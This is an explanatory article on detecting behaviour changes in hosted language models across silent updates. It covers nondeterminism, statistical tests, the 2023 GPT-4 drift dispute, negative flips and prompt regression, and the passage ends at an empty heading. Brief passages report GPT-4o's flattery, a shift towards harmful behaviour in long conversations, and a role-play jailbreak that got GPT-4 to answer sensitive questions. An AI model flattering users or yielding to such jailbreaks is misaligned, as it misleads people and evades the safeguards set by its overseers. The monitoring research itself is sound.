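# Behavioural monitoring of AI systems across updates that preserve their external interface

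## What can change behind a fixed interface, and what an outside observer sees

Behavioural monitoring of an AI system means watching what the system does over time to notice when it has changed. It matters most for systems that run on someone else's computers. A person or program that uses a large language model usually sends text to an endpoint, which is an address on a company's servers, and names the model that should answer. The model's name, the address and the format of requests and replies form the interface. The company can change nearly everything behind the interface while leaving the interface the same. A silent update is a change of this kind that the company doesn't tell users about.

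In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to an endpoint where Crusoe, a cloud computing company, served the model DeepSeek-R1-0528. They asked for a reply of one token, which is a word or part of a word. Between July and December 2025 they detected one change, when a different token became the most likely reply. The request and the model's name had stayed the same. From outside, they could not tell what Crusoe had altered, or whether the change mattered to anyone using the endpoint for real work.

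### The layers behind an endpoint

A reply depends on several layers of software and hardware, and each of them can change while the others stay put.

- The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes them.
- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's text. Editing it takes minutes and can affect every reply, as users of xAI's Grok found in 2025.
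- Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the candidates that the model offers.
- The number format can change too. Providers can store the weights with fewer bits per number (quantisation), which saves memory and makes every calculation a little coarser.
- Hardware and compilers: new chips, or a new version of the software that turns the model's arithmetic into instructions for them, may add up the same numbers in a different order.
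- Routing decides which server handles a request, and sometimes which model.
- The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a change of this kind on 30 October 2026, when the company made context compaction, the condensing of a long conversation, run in the background by default for its hosted agents. OpenAI warned that this might use more tokens.

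*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) adds the outside world to the list of things that can change the behaviour of agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results. An agent that consults a live database or web page may behave differently from one day to the next because someone edited its contents, even though the provider changed nothing.

Companies' promises of stability cover only some of these changes. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and to release any new version under a new name. It also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, made a similar promise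 in a June 2025 comment reprinted on Willison's blog (2025). He said that OpenAI never silently changes the models in its API, with the explicit exception of chatgpt-4o-latest.

Names of that kind are meant to be moved to new models. OpenAI pointed the successor name, chat-latest, at a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. But behaviour can also change behind an ordinary name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had degraded how both models understood pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI announced all of these changes, so none was a silent update, but a customer who does not read changelogs could have detected them only from the models' replies.

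### Why one differing reply proves nothing

A language model does not produce a reply in one piece. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 1, then, two identical requests to this unchanged toy model would begin with different tokens about 53% of the time. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so replies that part early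 tend to stay apart.

With the temperature set to zero, the software takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, but replies still vary because of rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, this format can only represent numbers about 0.008 apart. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is enough to round the total up to the next number the format can represent, but if they are added to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.

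On a busy server, the order of addition depends on other customers' requests. The server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason replies vary at temperature zero. Willison quotes the company as saying that the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it. The company tested this with 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

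Yuan and colleagues put the same questions to four models at temperature zero, under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. At the point where one pair of replies diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the second run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Test scores also varied. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With so few problems, a single answer changes the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Because scores can vary this much without an update, a one-point drop is hard to interpret.

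Engineers who control the server can remove the effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that keeps the order of the sums the same for every batch size. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per set, and the new mode produced only one. The new mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

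Observers who read log probabilities instead of text also see variation between identical requests. Log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and some endpoints return them along with the text. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability fluctuated around its average. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats such variation as a shift in the token probabilities that may also affect performance at temperatures above zero. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may get slightly different outputs, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, and offers a "system fingerprint" field to help them track such changes.

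The relevant comparison before and after a suspected update is therefore between output distributions, meaning the probabilities of all the replies the system could give to an input. The Crusoe finding provides some evidence because it rests on many hourly answers from before and after the change, and a single pair of answers would have provided almost none.

### Comparing two distributions

An observer can only collect samples from an output distribution, and can use a two-sample test to judge whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. One common version pools the old and new replies, splits the pool at random into two groups thousands of times, and counts how often the two groups differ at least as much as the old and new replies do. If that happens in fewer than, say, 5% of the splits, the observer reports a change.

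The false alarm rate of such a test is the chance that it reports a change when there is none, and the observer sets this by choosing the threshold, here 5%. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real change, which depends on the size of the change and the number of samples. When power is low, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A stricter threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the power, so researchers often compare detectors by ROC AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

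If batching shifts the probabilities in a live service, replies collected at night and at noon might come from slightly different distributions with no update in between. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate the causes. They count any systematic difference as a change, because any of the causes could affect an application or spoil a piece of research. This is reasonable for a user of the service, but it means that an alarm alone is not evidence that anyone updated the model.

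How much an observer can learn from each request depends on access. With black-box access, the observer sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds some log probabilities, and white-box access lets the observer inspect the model's weights and internal workings. (Usage varies. Chauvin and colleagues call their own method black-box, although it reads log probabilities.) Only 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) that answered their requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns none and does not let the caller set the temperature. With white-box access, an observer can easily check whether the weights have changed by comparing two files, but cannot learn anything about the system prompt, the router or the harness from the weights alone.

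A regression test is a fixed test that developers rerun after an update to see whether something that used to work has stopped working. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between them. Keeping the test fixed matters because inputs can drift. If customers start to ask harder questions, an unchanged model will fail more often.

### How many requests a test needs

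Suppose a company uses a model to answer its customers' questions, and 2% of the replies fail by some criterion that the company has written down. It suspects an update and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 4%. The usual approximate formula for the number of test requests per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $1-\beta$ is the power. The two $z$ terms are points on the standard normal curve: 1.96 for a false alarm rate of 5% in a two-sided test, which would raise an alarm for a fall as well as for a rise, and 0.84 for a power of 80%. Putting in the numbers gives

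$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0196 + 0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

To detect a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the company needs about 1,140 requests to each version, and it can expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new. With only 100 requests to each, it should expect 2 failures and 4, and its chance of detecting the doubling is about 13% by the same approximation. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, takes about 3,820 requests per version, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

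The formula assumes that the requests are independent and resemble the company's real traffic. Sending 57 prompts 20 times each also makes 1,140 requests, but it covers only 57 situations. The company also needs to collect the old version's replies before the update, because that version may be unavailable afterwards. The 5% applies to a single test. A monitor that ran a new test every hour at that threshold would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a system that never changed, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold.

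### Three questions about an update

Someone who suspects an update may want to know whether anything has changed, how the behaviour differs, or whether the difference matters to anyone. People easily confuse these questions, and evidence on one can be almost useless for answering the others.

The Crusoe result is evidence that something changed, but a change in the most likely token in reply to a meaningless letter doesn't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or ruder to customers. The comparison of 2% with 4% does describe a difference in behaviour, but only in the kind of failure the company thought to define.

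Whether a difference matters depends on the use. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries that an agent might write, one selecting records marked "active" and the other also including those marked "pending". The queries differ by only a few characters, but their results may differ a great deal. Two answers to a factual question can have almost no wording in common and still serve the reader equally well. No statistic on the outputs can determine which differences matter. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, therefore defines a monitoring system as one that flags outputs that depart from expectations, which people have to state.

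OpenAI classes changes in a model's behaviour between snapshots (dated versions that it offers as stable) as backwards-compatible, meaning that they should not break a customer's software. This is correct for the interface, since the same request still gets a reply in the same format. But a customer whose carefully tuned prompt stops working on the new snapshot will probably not consider the change backwards-compatible.

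Which of the three questions can be answered varies from case to case. Hourly monitoring of commercial endpoints has detected changes that nobody outside the companies can explain. Users who objected to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 knew without a statistical test that the update mattered to them. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's own tests missed faults in Claude.

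## ChatGPT in 2023: changed scores and the dispute over their meaning

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced from their own use that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied that it had degraded the model. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* (2023), some journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber and others declared that it was. The figures were accurate, but on a fairer set of questions the fall was about a third as large, and even that is hard to interpret.

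### Two snapshots, four tasks

OpenAI offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The researchers, from Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, put the same questions to all four snapshots. The first version of their paper covers four tasks, including mathematics, sensitive questions and code. The mathematics questions asked whether a number, such as 17077, was prime, and told the model to think step by step. The sensitive questions were ones a model is not supposed to answer, and the researchers labelled every reply by hand. For code, they gave the models recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against its own tests.

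| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, correct | 500 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 100 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Code, accepted as sent | 50 | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

Both models improved by about two points on the fourth task, a set of 467 visual puzzles. When the researchers put the sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak, a role-play prompt meant to get round a model's refusals, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June.

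Random variation between replies cannot explain the large differences in scores on the prime-number questions. GPT-4's average answer to these questions also shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning steps and wrote only "No".

### A test made only of primes

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), published the main objection within weeks in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime".

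A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a model's answer does not depend on the number at all, and that it answers "prime" with probability $q$. If a fraction $\pi$ of the test numbers are prime, the model's expected accuracy is

$$A = \pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q)$$

On a test made only of primes, $\pi = 1$ and the accuracy is $q$. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100%, and after an update that makes it always answer "not prime" it scores 0%, although it could not tell primes from composites before or after. On a test made only of composites, the same update would raise the score from 0% to 100%. On a balanced test, with $\pi = 1/2$, the accuracy is 50% whatever the value of $q$.

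Chen and colleagues accepted the point in substance and added 500 composites to the test. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March version got 488 of the primes and 352 of the composites right. The June version got 511 numbers right in total. If 12 of these were primes, as in the first version of the paper, the other 499 were composites.

| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
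|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Last-digit rule | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

On these figures, the June version answered "not prime" to 987 of the 1,000 questions. The March version did better, but perhaps without doing much mathematics. The last-digit rule in the table answers "not prime" if a number ends in an even digit or a 5, and "prime" otherwise. Between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, 60% of numbers end that way and about 11% are prime, so the rule correctly identifies roughly 67% of the composites (0.60 divided by 0.89). If the researchers sampled composites evenly from that range, this rule would have matched the March version's score.

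This doesn't prove that the March version worked that way, but it fits the examples in the revised paper. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, which are divisible by 2 and 5 respectively, but wrongly wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 leaves a remainder (4323 is 3 times 1441). It also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four models "equally awful". They had left out every composite with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, and without these easy cases the March version's advantage disappeared.

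The two sides also interpret the same reply differently. Asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139, wrote that none of them divides 19997, and answered that it is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the reply contains no division, and call this pretending to run the procedure. Chen and colleagues print the reply as an example of correct reasoning, and add that a second attempt at the same question explicitly checked each prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that there is a grey area, and say that a reply giving the remainder for every prime would be clear evidence of real checking.

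### Code that failed because of its wrapping

GPT-4's code score fell from 52% to 10% because of a change in formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put three backquotes and the word "python" before its code and three more backquotes after it, which makes a chat window display the text as code. LeetCode tried to run the whole reply and rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had never checked whether the code itself was correct, so the newer model lost marks for formatting meant to help the user.

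The revised paper includes the missing check, in which Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code from the replies. GPT-4's score then rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, and GPT-3.5's from 46% to 48%. The decline disappeared, but there is little evidence that either model improved. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 50 problems in March and 35 in June, and if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 6% of the time.

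Formatting can also produce an apparent improvement. One of the four tasks that the researchers added used an agent built with LangChain, a framework for writing programs around language models. The agent searched Wikipedia to answer questions that require several facts, and GPT-4's score with it rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the published example, the March version correctly concluded that two politicians were both Democrats but did not put its answer in the form LangChain expected, so the program returned an error message. Some of the gain therefore came from better compatibility with LangChain.

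Another of the new tests has the weakness the critics had complained of. To measure how well GPT-4 followed instructions, the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific abstracts and told it to put the answer in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The researchers themselves reported that the June version used the brackets but capitalised "Yes". A program looking for the exact characters "[yes]" would have failed on nearly every reply, though a human reader would hardly have noticed the change. Other failures in the same set were clearer. Told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when responding to sensitive questions, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

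### Ability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor base their criticism on a distinction between capability and behaviour. A model's capabilities are what it can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does in response to the prompt it is given. They argue that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. Behaviour should therefore change a lot between snapshots, while capabilities should change little. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ask whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt's wording.

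The argument shows that the first paper had no good evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability, but GPT-4 may still have lost some. The expectation that it kept its ability is based on how companies usually train models, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what the company had done to this one.

The best evidence is a task that Chen and colleagues added in reply. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each of 500 questions asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, so a model could not score well by favouring yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The June version answered "1" about three quarters of the time, and always answering "1" would have scored about 33%.

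This decline is not an artefact of a lopsided answer key, because no constant answer comes near 83.6%. But the researchers also asked the questions without the instruction to think step by step:

| GPT-4 on happy numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version. Almost all of the decline came from the instruction's smaller effect, which fell from 56.6 points in March to 3.2 in June. The instruction helped less because the June version had largely stopped writing out its working, and a language model that writes no intermediate steps has to produce the count at once. Replies averaged over 2,000 characters in March and 10 in June. These figures fit the critics' view that the model still had the ability but the old prompt no longer brought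 it out. They cannot settle the matter, because they include no June replies in which the model wrote out the steps.

### What the old prompts were worth

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction offers little comfort to someone with a working product. Users work hard to find prompts that suit their purpose, and a change of behaviour can break those prompts as thoroughly as a loss of ability would. A program that passed GPT-4's code straight to a Python interpreter worked about half the time with the March snapshot and a tenth of the time with the June one, even though the code inside the wrapping was no worse. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built data interfaces on GPT, described the same experience to Scientific American, in which a developer comes to trust a certain behaviour, it changes without notice, and the whole application starts to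 malfunction.

A comparison in the revised paper shows beyond reasonable doubt that the models' behaviour changed. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. When asked every question twice, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%. The difference between the versions was therefore about four times the larger of these two rates. GPT-4 changed more, answering 97.6% of the poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions.

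An average can hide such changes. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing examination fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes but also got some questions wrong that the March version had got right; software engineers call these new errors negative flips. This is partly why James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. OpenAI conceded on 20 July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks even though most of its metrics had improved.

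The researchers measured the size of a known change, not a hidden one. OpenAI had published the two snapshots under separate dates, and the researchers chose them because they were different, so a false alarm was not possible. They found no evidence for the popular theory that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 on purpose to save money, and Matei Zaharia, another co-author, confirmed to the critics that the paper did not suggest this. Customers could avoid an update by using a dated snapshot, but only temporarily, because OpenAI kept each one for a few months and then required developers to move. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got weaker and thought the lack of release notes might matter more. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways (Willison, 2023).

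### Tracking by benchmark after 2023

Chen and colleagues recommended that companies relying on a language model run similar tests on their own applications. Rerunning benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, is a possible but laborious way to track a service. Tu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT month by month in *ChatLog*. Its score on a reading-comprehension benchmark fell from 58.07% in March 2023 to 48.20% in April. Its score on recognising emotions rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% by September. Tu and colleagues inferred from jumps like these that OpenAI might have updated the model in March and in June, but the scores alone could not confirm it.

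DailyBench, a project that Jacob Phillips started in 2025, came closer to continuous monitoring. It ran a version of HELM Lite, a collection of standard language-model tests, on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. This is about 25 cents per run, or $1,800 a year for five models, and covering the hundreds of endpoints listed on OpenRouter would cost far more. The hourly one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues use are much cheaper.

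Researchers still compare a model's behaviour on different dates. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a single model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. It also reviews such studies back to 2023 and finds that none states its resolution, the smallest change its measurements could reliably distinguish from noise. The closest thing to a baseline it found in the published studies was the rate at which each GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed with itself.

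## Regression tests: prompts and users that depended on the old version

Chen and colleagues advise companies to keep testing their own applications, which amounts to regression testing, an old practice in software engineering. Each test pairs an input with the output it should produce. Many tests come from past bugs, so that a fixed bug cannot return unnoticed. If a billing program has always turned a price of £50 into £60 with tax and now gives £59, that one failure shows that something broke.

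With a language model, one failed test is much weaker evidence. Many different summaries of the same report can be good, so there is no single right output to compare with. Replies also vary at random, so a test may pass one day and fail the next with no change to the system. Programmers call such tests flaky. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) counts this randomness among the most fundamental obstacles to testing agents, whose tool calls and intermediate steps vary along with their final answers.

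Users also come to depend on undocumented behaviour. One practitioner interviewed for *Zeno* (2023) worked on a product that needed transcripts to include filler words such as "um". After a model update, Google's voice-to-text service stopped detecting them, and the team had to switch to Amazon's. A test that compared Google's transcripts with text without filler words might have scored the change as an improvement.

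### Counting negative flips

Suppose a company has 1,000 test cases with agreed answers. The old version of its model gets 900 right and the new version gets 920 right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen by two points in spite of 40 negative flips, from right to wrong. If $a_i$ is 1 when the old version gets case $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the same for the new version, the negative flip rate over $N$ cases is

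$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i(1-b_i)$$

which here is 40/1,000, or 4%. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, defined a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

In the example this is 860/900, or 95.6%. The negative flip rate equals the old accuracy times $(1-C)$.

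The two accuracies alone don't determine either measure. With 900 and 920 right answers, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 80, and the compatibility score anything from 100% down to 91.1%. The company therefore has to keep the old version's answer to every case as well as its total score.

Keeping the answers also gives a better test of whether the model improved. If the update were equally likely to flip an answer in either direction, 100 flips would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time.

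Some negative flips are noise. If a model gets a certain kind of question right nine times in ten, about 9% of those questions (0.9 × 0.1) will go from right to wrong on a second attempt, even without an update. So the company should first compare the old version with itself, as Chen and colleagues did with their poll questions, and worry only if the new version produces clearly more flips than that.

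### A better adviser and a worse team

A negative flip does the most harm where someone has learned to rely on the answer. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor using a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she trusts its wrong predictions and makes mistakes she would not have made with the old version.

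To test the idea, the researchers hired online workers to play a game. Each worker judged 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was initially right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for it. The true labels were random, so workers couldn't get better at judging the objects themselves and could only make money by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

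Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% at the 75th object. The pattern of errors stayed the same for one group of workers. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got an update that introduced new errors.

The payoffs explain why the third group did badly. Suppose Marvin fails on 20 objects in every 100, all of them blue squares, and a worker who has learned this accepts its advice on the other 80, earning $3.20. If the update leaves 15 errors in every 100, all on objects where she has learned to trust Marvin, then until she works out the new pattern she earns $2.60 on the 65 correct answers and loses $2.40 on the 15 wrong ones, for a net gain of 20 cents.

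In the experiment, the incompatible update made teams do worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, and the compatible update made them do better. However, all three groups received an update, so the "no update" score is an extrapolation. The workers also saw the outcome after every object, which let them relearn. People without that feedback may not notice an update.

The researchers then measured compatibility on real data about repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using two standard methods. The second was always better, but its compatibility score ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a model of hospital deaths whose ROC AUC had risen from 0.68 to 0.77. These scores are probably lower than a typical update would produce, because a 25-fold increase in training data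 is a bigger change than most updates, and a classifier trained on 200 examples may get some answers right by luck.

Ordinary training ignores compatibility because it penalises all errors in the same way, whatever the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y]\cdot L$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for the new model's error on an example, and the indicator is 1 if the old model $h_1$ got that example right. The penalty is therefore multiplied by $1+\lambda_c$ on examples the old model got right. Raising $\lambda_c$ improved compatibility, with little loss of accuracy at first and a growing loss later.

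### Prompts that aged badly

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how well the same prompts work on successive versions of a hosted model. They gave five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, the job of labelling texts as toxic or non-toxic. One set of texts held 1,000 public comments and the other 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They tried four prompts on each, at temperature zero. These are the accuracies on the public comments:

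| Model | Simple instruction | Instruction after the text | Detailed instruction | Instruction with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

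Treating every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update gives 80 comparisons across the two sets of texts. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, and by more than five points in 33 of those. The effect also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy fell 9.6 points with the simple instruction and rose 4.1 points with the prompt that included examples. A developer who called the model by its undated name would have received this update without being told. The detailed instruction was the best choice for four models in a row, but on the fifth it fell 8.7 points behind the prompt with examples.

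The accuracies can mislead because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, more than any figure in the table. The all-prime test had a more severe form of the same weakness. This imbalance may also explain the study's oddest result. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the comments by about 12 points on average but lowered it on the GitHub discussions, where 74 of the 174 texts were toxic, by about 17. A model that had become less likely to call a text toxic would do better on the comments and worse on the discussions. Ma and colleagues suspect a change in the training method, which could have had that effect.

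Across all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong (negative flips). In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved, the model still lost at least one previously correct answer. To find out whether the flips were borderline cases, the researchers asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the negative flips, the model gave the same label all 20 times, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for most of them.

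When one answer in nine goes wrong, treating each failure as a bug would raise more alarms than a developer could handle, and overall accuracy is too coarse to show what needs fixing. Ma and colleagues propose testing slices, or groups of cases with something in common, and raising an alarm when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. In the GitHub set, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the negative flips. Among the toxic discussions, insults aimed at code made up 21.6% of the cases but 33.3% of the flips.

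Sample size is again a problem when slices are small. On a slice of 40 cases, accuracy has to fall from 90% by about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming the two sets of replies are independent. There were only 16 toxic GitHub discussions about code.

### Training an update to keep old answers

A developer who has the weights can try to prevent negative flips instead of just counting them. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024), from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, studied openly available models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for one task. When a developer replaces the underlying model, the adapter has to be retrained. After the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of all questions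 went from right to wrong, so the new version kept only about 86% of the old one's correct answers.

Their remedy is to train the new adapter a second time, with both versions as teachers. At each token, training pulls the adapter's probabilities towards those of the new version if the adapter's top choice is correct, and towards those of the old version if it is wrong. Only the finished adapter and the new model have to run afterwards.

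| Update and test | Accuracy after ordinary update | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary | Negative flips, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.91% | 79.53% | 10.27% | 6.10% |
| Llama 1 to 2, school mathematics | 33.09% | 36.66% | 8.49% | 7.58% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.02% | 77.86% | 3.09% | 3.33% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 30.02% | 26.99% | 2.01% | 1.97% |

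The paper's claim of a cut of up to 40% comes from the first row, which is the best case. Part of that cut comes from general improvement, since the retrained model made about a quarter fewer errors of any kind. The method did little when the new model was already much better than the old one. In the last row, it lowered accuracy by three points because the old model, which served as the teacher, got only 3.4% of the problems right.

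Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to count flips on a task with no single right answer. They scored summaries of conversations by how many words they shared with a reference summary, and counted any fall in the score as a negative flip. Llama 2's average score was slightly higher than Llama 1's, yet 49% of its summaries scored lower. A summary that loses one shared word counts the same as one that loses the whole point of the conversation, so the 49% is better evidence of how many summaries changed than of how many got worse.

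Another of their measures counts cases where both versions are wrong in different ways. They argue that users learn to work around a model's mistakes, and that new mistakes disrupt those workarounds even when accuracy stays the same. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it on users.

### Regression tests for agents

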